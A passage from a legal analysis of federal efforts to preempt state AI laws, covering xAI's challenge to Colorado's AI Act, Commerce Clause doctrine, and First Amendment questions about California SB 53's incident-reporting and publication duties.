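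The order had barred the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) and the state's own use of AI. It left room for exceptions on "other topics" but did not name incident reporting. The exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress, so they would not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list.

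### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. It required companies to take steps to prevent the systems from discriminating, and to make certain disclosures and reports. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quoted Weiser himself calling the law "really problematic". The company made four constitutional claims, according to the trade publication HR Dive: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The law firm Baker Botts explains that xAI objected both to altering what its chatbot Grok says on contested subjects and to disclosing how it reduces bias. On commerce, it argued that Colorado was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, since xAI has its headquarters in California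 and no offices in Colorado.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24 with a narrower claim. It argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting racial groups or the sexes differently, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That claim would not work against SB 53, which does not classify anyone by race or sex. The department may have chosen it partly because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private equal protection cases.

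xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case before any judge had ruled on the merits, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Colorado could not penalize violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado had agreed to this, although some accounts described it as a federal court blocking the law.

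Legislators introduced a replacement bill on May 1, and the governor signed it on May 14. The new law scales the old one back considerably, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), and EPIC noted that it may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The FTC's July proposal still uses Colorado's "recently revised" act as an example of a law that might lead companies to deceive people.

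Colorado is weak evidence that federal pressure can defeat a state law without winning in court, because many of the state's own leaders already disliked the law. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and later supported a ten-year federal moratorium, and a state working group proposed a narrower version of the law on March 17, before anyone sued (Proskauer (2026)). The lawsuit probably sped up the legislature's work. California's leaders, by contrast, are moving toward stricter rules, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

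### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even if Congress has not legislated. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and the order lists it first among the grounds for challenging state AI laws.

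The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so the law's costs fell mostly on farmers who could not vote in California. The farmers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. They did not claim that California was favoring its own producers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the farmers' proposed rule because many ordinary state laws affect what people do in other states.

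The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument too, but only by 5 to 4, and the majority was divided over why. Some justices thought judges could not weigh a farmer's costs against a voter's moral objection to cruelty. Others thought the farmers had not alleged a large enough burden.

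SB 53 should be easier to defend than the pork law. It treats laboratories in San Francisco and Seattle alike, and neither has to rebuild anything to comply with the reporting duty. A short report costs a trivial amount for a company that can pay to train a frontier model, and the benefit is a warning about mass casualties. A court can weigh that cost against that benefit more easily than it can weigh the pork law's financial costs against its moral benefits.

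A developer's best argument would be that SB 53 reaches too far beyond California. California's pork law applied only to meat sold in the state, whereas SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, not where it does business. If a company trained a model in Texas, used it only there and hurt someone there, California would have little reason to demand a report. New York reduced this problem by limiting its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California could argue that a dangerous model in Texas can attack computers in Los Angeles within seconds, but a judge might still excuse the Texas company. That ruling would not help the large developers, which all have customers in California.

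A French or Chinese developer could add that SB 53 interferes with foreign commerce. In such cases, courts also consider whether a state has prevented the country from speaking with one voice. This argument would be difficult to win after *Barclays*, in which California kept its tax on multinational companies despite protests from much of the developed world.

### Compelled speech and confidential reports

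The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The order asks the Commerce Department to look for state reporting laws that violate the amendment. A First Amendment challenge to SB 53 is probably more promising than one based on interstate commerce.

Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a company give customers plain facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies submit reports, which the state would publish, on how they define and handle categories such as hate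 speech and disinformation.

Incident reports to Cal OES are confidential, which helps the state because the developer does not have to address the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to telling the federal securities regulator what its clients owned. A federal appeals court upheld the duty to file the information confidentially and compared it to the routine disclosures that government needs to function. Factories similarly report chemical spills, and hospitals report infections.

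Confidentiality is not a complete defense, however. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names secret, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential documents online, and it rarely used the information to investigate anyone. But the case concerned the freedom to join a group without fear of reprisal, and a laboratory reporting a theft has no comparable interest.

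*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is more worrying for the state. A California law on children's privacy required online companies to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the reports to the attorney general on request. California pointed out that the public would never see them. The Ninth Circuit still held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies judge what content was harmful and plan how to reduce the risk. The court also held that compelled speech can violate the First Amendment even when it is made only to the government.

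Three of the four items in an SB 53 incident report are close to plain facts: the date, a description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The fourth, the reasons the incident qualifies, requires some judgment about whether a statutory definition applies, but not about anyone's ideas. A court would very likely uphold this reporting requirement. An internal-use summary carries more legal risk because it contains a company's views about what its model might do. The state can still answer that the developer only has to summarize assessments it has already made, and that the danger of a model helping someone build a weapon is a technical question.

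The duty to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports is more open to legal challenge because the audience is the public. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to speak publicly on a controversial subject, catastrophic AI risk. xAI made a similar argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal court refused to block that law in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country.

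If courts upheld the confidential reporting requirement but struck down the publication duties, foreign governments would lose the public documents they can read now and might never see the confidential reports. Sending those reports abroad could also weaken the state's defense of the reporting requirement. California's strongest argument is that developers report only to a regulator with a good reason to receive the information. Each additional recipient weakens that argument a little, so the state would do well to limit any foreign sharing to governments that need the information for safety.

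### Foreign policy and national security as legal arguments

The administration often describes state AI laws as a threat to national security, but the constitutional claim it announced in Colorado is about equal protection. The press release about that case also quotes Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, as saying that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", but a senior official's remark to the press cannot displace a state law.

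In May 2025 the Justice Department sued New York and Vermont over laws that charge oil companies for climate damage, claiming among other things that the laws intruded on foreign affairs. It could make the same claim against a state that sent AI incident reports to other governments. If it challenged a duty to report to Cal OES, it would face the difficulty of arguing foreign affairs preemption without a relevant treaty, statute or executive agreement.

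The order itself would not fill that gap. Its policy is to preserve American dominance in AI through a light national framework, but it did not set up that framework, and it makes no commitment to any foreign government. If a judge asked which federal policy SB 53 obstructed, the Justice Department would point mainly to rules that the administration hoped Congress would write.
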